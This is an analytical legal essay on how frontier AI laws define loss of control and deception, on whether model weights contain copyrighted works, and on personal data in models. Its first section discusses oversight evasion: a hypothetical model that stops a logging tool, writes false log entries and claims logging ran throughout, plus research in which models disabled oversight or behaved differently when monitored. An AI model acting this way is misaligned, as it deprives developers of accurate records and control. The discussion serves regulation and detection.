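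A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. That behaviour counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

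The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has almost the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. Developers must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers above the $500 million threshold.

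The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might argue that its model's own behaviour was such a factor, but California's AB 316 would probably rule out that argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, used plainer wording. Its "safety incidents" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom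 vetoed it.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The bill copies California's deception clause but makes any loss of control reportable, even if nobody is hurt.

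The EU relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An appendix lists model "propensities", or tendencies, that can lead to such risks. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives "misalignment with human intent" and "lawlessness" as examples.

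| Term | Conduct that triggers it | State of mind implied | Who must detect it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evading the control" (SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | Escaping human control, with catastrophic results | An aim to escape | Developer, in advance | Assess and reduce the risk |
| Crime if a human did it (same three) | Unsupervised killing, assault, extortion or theft, with catastrophic results | Unclear | Developer, in advance | Assess and reduce the risk |
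| "Deceptive techniques" (same three) | Misleading the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring | An aim to subvert | Developer, in real use | Report |
| Behaviour no user requested (SB 1047) | Autonomous behaviour that increases the risk of critical harm | None | Developer | Report |
| "Loss of control" (FRONTIER Act) | Not defined | None stated | Developer | Report |
| "Scheming behavior" (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Deceiving designers or operators | An aim to deceive | Government testers | Take part in testing, or stay off the market |
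| "Loss-of-control scenario" (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Any of seven things, from breaking an operator's rule to subverting shutdown | None for most of the seven | Government testers | Take part in testing, or stay off the market |
| "Propensities" (EU Code) | A tendency across many outputs | None, if evaluators measure a frequency | Provider, through evaluations | Assess and reduce the risk |

### Verbs that imply an aim

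If a faulty backup script copies a model to the wrong server, the model has left its developer's control, but few people would say it had evaded anyone. "To subvert" raises a similar problem in the deception clause, because it seems to describe the techniques' purpose. The EU's ban on manipulation covers a technique with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, but SB 53 has no such alternative. A developer could admit that its model sent false status messages to the monitoring software and still argue that nothing proves the model sent them to subvert it.

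Some readers make the clause even stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises it as covering a model that "deliberately" evades safeguards, although the clause does not contain that word. A court would do better to ask how the technique affected the monitoring. The legislature's stated aim was to give the government timely information, and its findings list loss of control under "malicious uses and malfunctions", which hardly suggests a concern with a model's intent. The FRONTIER Act uses "knowingly", but only for false statements that a developer makes in its own reports.

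The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes furthest in describing deception and loss of control. It lists "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as a form of scheming, so testers would have to establish a model's true objective before they could say the model was hiding it. The bill also defines AI by its "human-defined objectives", then treats a system as out of control if it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Both provisions can apply to one system, but a developer's lawyers could dispute how they fit together.

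The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. A chatbot that answers in French after being told to use English "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". This breadth matters less in a testing programme than it would in a reporting duty. But if the testers counted every such lapse, almost every model would score close to 100 per cent for adverse incidents, and Congress would learn nothing from the results.

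The EU Code uses equally colourful nouns but is easier to apply. It explains "lawlessness" as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position. That resembles the standard of negligence and requires no finding about the model's purpose. Evaluators can also measure a propensity as a rate, such as 3 per cent for a model that breaks such a duty in 30 of 1,000 test tasks.

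The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws mainly on the Code. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which engineers can test by trying to do those things. The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also apply whatever the model's aim, because they depend on the harm. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

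### If a human had done it

The crime-if-human test relies on mental states, the part of criminal law that is hardest to apply to software. A killing is murder only if the killer had a particular state of mind. In California, the least demanding form of ordinary murder requires conscious disregard of a danger to human life, which was the issue in the case of Marjorie Knoller's dogs. Theft usually requires intent to deprive the owner of the property. An investigator must therefore decide what the hypothetical human was thinking before deciding whether a model's conduct would have been murder or theft.

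Suppose an AI agent manages electricity for a group of hospitals without supervision and has been instructed to cut costs. It switches off equipment it has classified as idle, and 60 patients die.

| Treatment of the mental element | Question for the investigator | Do the hospital deaths count? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose it | Would this be murder if a person had done it with the necessary state of mind? | Yes, and so would any fatal error |
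| Find it in the machine | Did the agent meet a functional test of purpose or awareness? | Only if its predictions or behaviour reveal that the deaths were part of its calculation |
| Drop it | Did the agent cause the deaths? | Yes |

A more careful way to suppose the mental element is to imagine a human with the same information as the agent. If the equipment list marked the ventilators as life support, a jury would probably infer that anyone who switched them off knew the danger. The jury would not infer this if the list wrongly marked them as spare fans. This approach avoids any finding about the software's mind, but it relies on inferences that work for people. A person rarely overlooks the words "life support", but a model might, for reasons no human shares.

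California's drafters changed the test twice. An early version of SB 1047, quoted in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered large-scale damage from autonomous conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human". On its face, this included strict liability offences. The version the legislature passed was limited to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", along with soliciting or assisting such crimes. This narrowed the list of crimes but did not settle whether the mental element had to be present in the model.

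SB 53 names four crimes instead, which makes the list clearer but may leave out the hospital case. Under SB 1047, an investigator could have treated the deaths as involuntary manslaughter, which requires only gross negligence. SB 53 lists murder, which requires more than gross negligence, but not manslaughter. The FRONTIER Act refers to murder by "an individual" without specifying whether federal or state law defines the crime.

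For a duty to assess risks, the best solution is to drop the mental element. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion already excludes most mistakes, and the duty requires an assessment rather than imposing a criminal sentence. The main objection is that legislators who wrote "murder" rather than "killing" presumably chose the word deliberately, and courts dislike readings that make a word redundant. A drafter could avoid the dispute by listing the effects: killing or injuring people, threatening them to obtain property, or taking property without permission.

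### A model that disables a logging tool

Suppose a frontier developer uses its own model to speed up a slow database job on an internal server. A logging tool records every command the model issues. Partway through, the model issues a command that stops the tool, and the job finishes early. No one is hurt, and an engineer later notices the gap in the records.

Only SB 53's deception clause could apply. If the model states in its summary that it stopped the logger because the logger was slowing the database, it has misled nobody and the developer need not report the event. The answer is less clear if the model filled the gap with false entries and stated in its summary that logging had run throughout. Those entries are a deceptive technique on any ordinary reading, and the model used them against the developer's own monitoring. The clause would probably not apply if the logger had belonged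 to a customer, because it protects only the developer's controls.

The false entries must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. One episode in a database job probably doesn't do that, so the developer would not have to report it on these facts alone. The developer would have to report the episode if further evidence indicated that the behaviour was likely to recur where much more was at stake.

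Engineers can establish what happened from the command history and a copy of the log on another machine. To find out why, they could repeat the job 100 times under each of several conditions. If the model stops the logger in 40 runs when the logger slows the job, but in only 3 when it does not, the model was probably trying to finish faster. If it instead stops the logger about equally often in both conditions, in 40 and 38 runs, but in only 2 when the prompt mentions a second, protected log, then the behaviour depends on whether it will leave a trace. That would be good evidence of increased risk in a model with access to critical systems, because many of the developer's other safeguards rely on accurate records.

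These repeat runs are evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so they are not incidents themselves, but they are still evidence about the original event. However, a developer cannot exclude an event just by calling it a test. A speed benchmark is not designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer during one could still trigger the clause.

Under the RAISE Act, the substantive answer is the same, but the developer has less time to reach it. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If engineers finish the second set of trials at 10 a.m. on Thursday and the results are enough to establish that belief, the report is due by 10 a.m. on Sunday, even if a committee will not meet for another two weeks. Under SB 53, the developer could argue from the word "discovering"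 that the 15 days begin only when the committee reaches its conclusion.

New York's wording has its own gap, because a developer that never runs the trials may never learn the facts. Both statutes partly close this gap by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow those procedures.

The FRONTIER Act could make even the openly disclosed shutdown of the logger reportable, if it counts as a loss of control. It does not count under METR's definition, since the engineers could still direct the model and turn it off. It probably does under the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the model altered a safety constraint without authorisation. The hacking agent that Hilbert describes, which left its test environment and broke into an unrelated company, was out of control in almost any sense, but SB 53 probably would not have required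 its developer to report the incident, because nobody was injured.

The choice of a federal definition could matter more if Congress overrides state laws. A June 2026 draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

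### Scheming, or malfunction?

Many of these terms come from AI safety research, where their use is disputed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise researchers who, without enough evidence, describe model behaviour in mentalistic language, meaning words for beliefs, desires and intentions. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

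A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which researchers took as evidence of real linguistic ability. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. He may simply have learned to keep signing until food arrived.

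Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers had a different goal and gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes disabled it. The researchers called this scheming, but a model that follows an emphatic instruction might do the same. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they think the risk should be taken seriously.

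Their criticism also applies to incident reports. An official who reads that a model "deceived its developer" may assume someone has already ruled out more ordinary explanations. In the database example, the runs in which the logger did not slow the job serve as the kind of control the ape researchers lacked. SB 53 also excludes behaviour from tests designed to elicit it, which should keep most staged experiments out of the reports.

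A neutral alternative such as "malfunction" doesn't convey that the behaviour can depend on whether anyone is checking. Enough inspections will reveal a worn brake, because it fails whether or not an inspector is present, but a model that stops a logger only when no other record exists can pass every inspection and still do it in use. "Malfunction" also suggests that the product departed from its design, whereas this behaviour might result from training that rewarded fast work, just as the developers planned. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that models learned to leave cheating out of their written reasoning when developers monitored it. The institute's finding in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them strengthens the case for a separate category.

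A drafter can create that category without words such as "scheme" or "deceive". A developer might have to keep a record and investigate whenever a model in real use disables, alters or sends false information to a monitoring tool without authorisation. It would have to report the event if it found that the model did this more often when the input suggested that nobody would notice. The database figures of 38 and 2 would be enough to require a report, and nobody would have to decide what the model wanted. Since a model may recognise a test, finding no such difference should not be enough to end the investigation.

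## Deciding whether a model contains a copyrighted work

In copyright cases, the disputed words describe memory. An author who says that a model "contains" her novel is making a claim about its weights, which can matter even if no user has ever seen the model output a line of the book. Copyright owners control copying, so if the weights are a copy, a company may infringe each time it loads them onto a server or publishes them for download. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) adds that US courts could order the destruction of an infringing model, as they have with bootleg DVDs.

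### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by the law professor James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, separates the main terms. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, by any means. Extraction happens when a user gets such a copy out on purpose. A lawyer who types the first verse of a published poem to see whether the model produces the second is attempting extraction. Regurgitation happens when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended, so it includes a case where a student asks for a new poem about trains and receives a published one.

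Under these definitions, memorisation happens during training, before anyone types a prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a user can extract a text from a model, the text must be encoded in the parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be". Computer scientists generally accept this. Lawyers dispute Cooper and Grimmelmann's further conclusion that a model which has memorised a work is legally a copy of it.

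*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) calls "memorisation" an unfortunate choice of word because it suggests a student preparing for an exam. When applied to a model, the term is a functional description that holds whenever someone can reconstruct the text from the model.

### What fits in the weights

AI companies often argue that a model is far too small to hold its training data. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any string a model could predict was one it had stored. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same figure holds for a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity is:

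70 × 10⁹ × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 31.5 × 10⁹ bytes, or about 31 gigabytes

The companies are right that a model cannot contain everything it was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, and the weights could hold about 0.05 per cent of it.

The same arithmetic also helps authors, because the limit applies to all the works a model stores together, and an author is suing over one book. The text of the first Harry Potter novel takes up less than half a megabyte, so 31 gigabytes would have room for more than 60,000 books of that length if the model stored nothing else. Even the 450 megabytes that Wyczik (2025) calculates for a model with one billion parameters would hold about 900 such novels. The estimate of 3.6 bits therefore doesn't support the conclusion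 Wyczik draws from it in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, that models cannot store entire works verbatim.

Repetition largely determines which works a model retains. A blog post that appears once in the training data changes the weights only slightly, and later training may cancel the effect. The lyrics of a hit song appear on thousands of web pages, and each appearance moves the weights in the same direction, so the changes add up.

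### Measuring extraction

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90 per cent, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 50 per cent per token, the passage's probability is less than one in a thousand trillion. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in every 1,000 prompts. A model almost never reaches that threshold for a text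 it has not memorised.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance could not explain the result. An older model in the same family reproduced a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* in about 35 per cent of attempts.

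Commercial chatbots usually have safeguards against such copying, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four of them. The share of the first Harry Potter novel extracted ranged from about 4 per cent to nearly all of it, depending on the chatbot.

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's weights, so they have to send prompts and wait for a match. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one match is therefore:

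1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one output in 176 matches the copyrighted work. The figure of 176 comes from a German lawsuit over pop songs. At that rate, a single try will almost certainly fail, and 176 tries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one match. A claimant needs about 526 tries for a 95 per cent chance.

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

The claimant in that lawsuit was GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. On 11 November 2025, GEMA had already won a case against OpenAI in the same court, the Munich regional court, over ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics by nine German authors. The court held that the lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unauthorised copies, as were the chatbot's answers, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. The memorised lyrics counted as copies even though the models stored them as probability values. MediaLaws'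 *GEMA v OpenAI* explains the underlying theory that a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate the protected text on request.

The case against Suno, decided on 31 July 2026, was harder because the works were melodies. Suno is a US company whose software turns text prompts into songs. It had trained its models on millions of recordings, which it obtained by bypassing YouTube's download restriction. The recordings included six songs from GEMA's catalogue, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered 338 prompts containing a song's lyrics, title and style, with no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt, unchanged, between 4 and 176 times.

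According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that the same words can be set to many tunes, so if the output had the original melody, that melody must have come from the model. Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only six works, and that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in the training set. Suno itself had described this effect for popular songs.

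The judges compared the model to two kinds of file. A progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file, and an MP3 discards detail that listeners would not notice. Both are still copies, so scattered storage and lost detail were no defence for Suno. The comparison is less helpful on reliability, because an MP3 plays the same song every time, while Suno's software took as many as 176 attempts to match one song. The court answered that the law protects against reproduction "in any form" and doesn't require a copy to play back reliably.

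Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court distinguished open-ended prompts from steering prompts, which push the model towards a particular result with suggestions or judgments. It held that repeating an identical prompt is not steering, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same.

That is correct, but repeated tries also make a chance match more likely. If an unrelated melody had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing as the original, 176 tries would produce at least one false match about 16 per cent of the time. At 1 in 10,000, they would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Six recognisable tunes are very unlikely to have all arisen by chance, so the court was probably right about these songs. But it did not measure the chance of a false match, and it refused to appoint an expert because Suno had offered no alternative explanation.

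The court also used the distinction to decide who was responsible for the outputs, but it is less convincing for that purpose. A prompt with the full lyrics and title of "Daddy Cool" doesn't specify the music, so it is a good test of what the model has stored. But someone who enters that prompt probably wants "Daddy Cool". The court nonetheless treated Suno as the direct infringer, because Suno controlled the training and infrastructure and the user had only triggered the output.

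As an alternative ground, the court applied the test for companies that only help others to infringe. That test depends on a "central role" and intent. The court inferred intent from Suno's control over its algorithm and did not require knowledge of any particular song. Published research on memorisation and public tutorials on making cover versions supported the finding. This use of "intent" is functional, and it is broad because every AI company controls its algorithm. The research and tutorials are better evidence than control, since they show what Suno had reason to expect.

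The number of attempts helped Suno on one point. German law gives authors the right to control whether their works are made available at a time the user chooses, and the court held that a user who may need 176 attempts cannot choose the time. But GEMA won under a more general right of communication to the public, because Suno's service held the songs ready for retrieval. Suno can still appeal the judgment.

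### Photographs in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a case about an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which was trained partly on Getty's pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model did not "store or reproduce" Getty's works. Wyczik notes that the model's weights had never contained an infringing copy.

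By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its claim about the pictures that users generated. On the remaining copyright claim, Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs. It relied on a rule that an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered a model trained on its photographs, whatever the model now contained. The judge accepted that software can be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work.

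So the court never had to weigh evidence like GEMA's. Such evidence exists for Stable Diffusion, though not for Getty's photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most often repeated training images, generated 500 pictures for each and found about a hundred near-copies. A photographer whose work was nearly copied could have offered evidence that Getty lacked.

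In November 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court had not published a judgment by 6 December. If the court accepts Getty's reading of the import rule, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK without containing any of the work, and memorisation would matter less there than in Munich.

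### A dolphin story in Luxembourg

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question for Germany and the other member states in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case over the chatbot Gemini. The publisher's example was a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini to summarise the story, the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The publisher's story mentioned no pool, and Gemini's figures are inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

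The example is poor evidence of memorisation. Gemini can search the web and put an article into its context before it answers, so even a perfect summary would not prove that the article was in the weights. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, concluded that nothing suggested Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical.

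He discussed those questions anyway, for completeness. He addressed "the trained model in itself" in a part of the opinion on whether training involves acts of reproduction, and warned that his views on hypothetical matters would sometimes be only provisional. A claimant should therefore not cite that passage as settled law.

Szpunar's general position on training is more favourable to AI companies than the Suno judgment. EU law's text and data mining exception allows copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, Szpunar thinks this exception normally covers training language models. The Munich judges agreed that it can cover preparing training data, but held that it does not cover works that end up in the weights. They also said that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation,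 training on protected works falls outside the exception entirely. The Court of Justice could reject that reasoning without deciding whether weights can be a copy.

### The American cases

American plaintiffs first tried a broader theory, that a model is a "derivative work" of everything in its training data, as a film is of the novel it adapts. In 2023 a California judge, William Orrick, dismissed a version that artists had brought against Stability AI, and another, Vince Chhabria, dismissed one that authors had brought against Meta. At a hearing, Chhabria said the theory would require people to find Meta's model similar to Sarah Silverman's book, an idea that "makes my head explode", as *the rare bug is an existential threat* quotes him.

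These rulings do not decide whether a model that has memorised a particular book contains a copy of it, and Lemley and Cooper consider that question still open in US courts. Orrick let the artists proceed in August 2024 after they amended their complaint. He reasoned that storing works as mathematical representations did not bar the claim at that early stage.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books. He still held that the training was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The authors had not alleged that users received infringing text, and he said they would have "a different case" if they had. So even a proven copy in the weights may be lawful in the US.

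In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the plaintiffs' own tests extracted no more than about 50 words of any of their books from Meta's models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, but J.K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. Because a model may reproduce one book but not another, proof has to concern a particular book. This also makes class actions harder, since a match for one author's book doesn't prove that the model contains the other authors' books.

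In a May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office took the view that whether a model's weights contain a copyrighted work depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protectable expression from it. The report does not bind the courts, and it leaves open the harder question of how a claimant proves retention.

### How easy must extraction be?

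The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Congress wrote this definition for films and tapes, which give the same result each time. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, courts will most likely apply the definition functionally to AI, and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of these disputes.

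The test works in the clearest cases. A model that generates a whole novel from its first few words contains a copy, while one that produces a paragraph of it only after a million prompts probably does not. Between those extremes, "straightforward" is vague. One of the Suno songs took only a few tries, but another took up to 176, which would take a person hours but a program only minutes.

A second problem is that the answer can change while the weights stay the same. If someone publishes a better prompt, extraction becomes straightforward and the model then counts as a copy. If the company adds a filter that blocks the output, extraction becomes difficult, although anyone who obtained the weights could still reconstruct the book. A court could remove the filter's effect by testing the weights without it, but it would still have to specify how skilled the imagined user is.

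Defendants object more basically that a model has not been shown to store a text just because a user can derive the text from it. Wyczik argues that a model that can reproduce a work does not necessarily store it in a legally relevant sense, because memorisation spreads through the weights and interacts with the model's general language ability. On this view, a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium.

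The objection is sound when the user supplies most of the text. If someone tells a chatbot to repeat a sentence, the answer shows only that the chatbot can follow instructions. Similarly, the digits of pi may well contain *Hamlet* in some code, but specifying where it starts would take roughly as much information as the play itself contains. The objection fails when a prompt of a few words produces 300 pages, because with random sampling turned off, the rest of the text can only come from the weights.

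A "normal use" requirement is different because it concerns what should count as a copy, not what the model retains. It would protect companies from findings based on expert attacks that no customer would attempt. It would also mean that a downloadable model might not count as containing a copy until hobbyists had removed its safeguards.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) proposes that evaluators set memorisation aside and judge outputs for the harms copyright law recognises. This approach suits disputes over chatbots, whose users see only outputs. It works less well for downloadable models, because the company distributes the weights themselves.

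### Where the rulings conflict

| Case | Claim about the model | Evidence on particular works | Result for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | It contains these lyrics | Matching chatbot answers | A copy |
| *GEMA v Suno* | It contains these six compositions | Matches from 338 prompts | A copy under German law, left open under US law |
| *Getty v Stability AI* | Making it in the UK would have infringed | None that it stored Getty's photographs | Not a copy |
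| *Like Company v Google* | Google trained it on our articles | None that Google did so | Provisional discussion only |
| Early US rulings (2023) | It derives from all its training data | None specific to the model's contents | Claims dismissed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | It retains compressed books | The judge assumed it | Training was fair use |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the claimants alleged and proved. GEMA chose particular songs and produced outputs that matched them. Getty accepted that its photographs were not in the weights, and the early American plaintiffs' theory did not depend on what any model had retained. A London judge with GEMA's evidence might have found that the model contained a copy, and the Munich judges might have rejected Getty's claim.

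The courts disagree about how to describe the weights. The London judge treated them as the product of learned patterns, which suggests that patterns and copies are different. The Munich judges treated a pattern specific enough to regenerate a melody as a copy of it. The experiments with books support the Munich view, because the same weights can hold general patterns for most books and nearly the whole text of a few.

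EU law can be read either way on whether a model contains a copy of a work. Its reproduction right covers copies "by any means and in any form", but Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* examines whether that should include a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive directly. The scope of the data mining exception is a separate legal dispute that better measurement of memorisation will not resolve.

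### Proving or rebutting retention

A novelist who wants to prove that a model contains her book should choose the book and the passages before she runs any test, and record how she chose them. If she searches 500 novels and presents the one that matched, the match is much weaker evidence. She also needs evidence that the company trained the model on the book. A match can provide some, but if thousands of websites quote the passage, the model may have memorised it from those sites.

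Anyone testing whether a model contains a work should put as little of its text as possible in the prompts and switch off web search. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that a detailed plot summary used as a prompt can contain the author's own phrases. An experiment called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used such summaries, and reported that specially retrained models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. The summaries were about half as long as the original excerpts and followed the same order. The researchers removed overlaps of five or more words, but shorter ones remained.

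The novelist should also fix the number of tries in advance and report every failure. OpenAI complained that *The New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain copies of its articles. With that many tries, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably appear. But if a company's expert gets no match in 1,000 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. And if the expert tested the public product, a filter may have hidden what the weights contain. A court can avoid much of these problems by ordering the company to calculate the probabilities directly, as Cooper and colleagues did for open models.

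Scientists use a similarity threshold to exclude coincidental matches, and the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* instead counted runs of five words, such as "two cups on the table", found anywhere in the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, it would have compared about 30,000 outputs, which together contain roughly a hundred times as much text as the book. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, of several hundred words, were genuine extraction, but considers its headline percentages invalid.

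Courts use a threshold to decide whether the output contains protected expression, so their conclusion can differ from that of a scientific test for memorisation. Wyczik criticises the OpenAI ruling for relying on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. A chorus of that length is below the scientific minimum but can be original enough for copyright, so the claimant needs stronger evidence that the match was not accidental. A model might also reproduce 50 tokens of a standard legal notice, which would prove memorisation but would not infringe copyright if the notice isn't protected.

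A control would show how many matches to expect by chance. The novelist could run the same test on a similar novel published after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have memorised. If 40 of 1,000 passages from her book match and none of 1,000 from the newer one do, coincidence is a poor explanation. If a five-word threshold gives 600 matches for her book and 580 for the newer one, the test has mostly measured how predictable English prose is. The same method would have worked in Munich, using lyrics that Suno's models had never processed and the same 176 tries for each song.

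## Deciding whether a model holds personal data, and ordering deletion

Data protection law raises the same factual question as copyright law, but someone whose details were in the training text usually wants to see, correct or delete them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people these rights over their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can exercise the rights against the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. If a model's weights are personal data, the rights may apply to the model itself, and every company that stores a copy needs a legal basis for doing so. Otherwise, the rights cover only the training files, the prompts and the answers.

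Suppose a piano teacher who is not a public figure hears that a chatbot has given out her birth date. An expert switches off web search and asks the model for the date 1,000 times. It generates the correct date 3 times and a wrong date 40 times. The other 957 answers contain no date.

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

In the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper, the city's regulator argued that a language model never stores personal data. The argument has five steps:

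1. A model processes fragments of text. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The fragment "ogen" also appears in the German word for "personal", and none of the fragments refers to Mia Müller.
2. Training keeps only the relationships between fragments. After "Mü", the model may rate "ller" as more likely than "he", which would make the German word for "effort". This is a fact about language, and the link to a particular person is lost.
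3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each one points to a particular person or to something that person owns. Fragments and their relationships do not.
4. A model produces new text rather than retrieving a stored entry, so an answer that matches the training data may be a coincidence.
5. Researchers have extracted training data, but under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and it may break German law.

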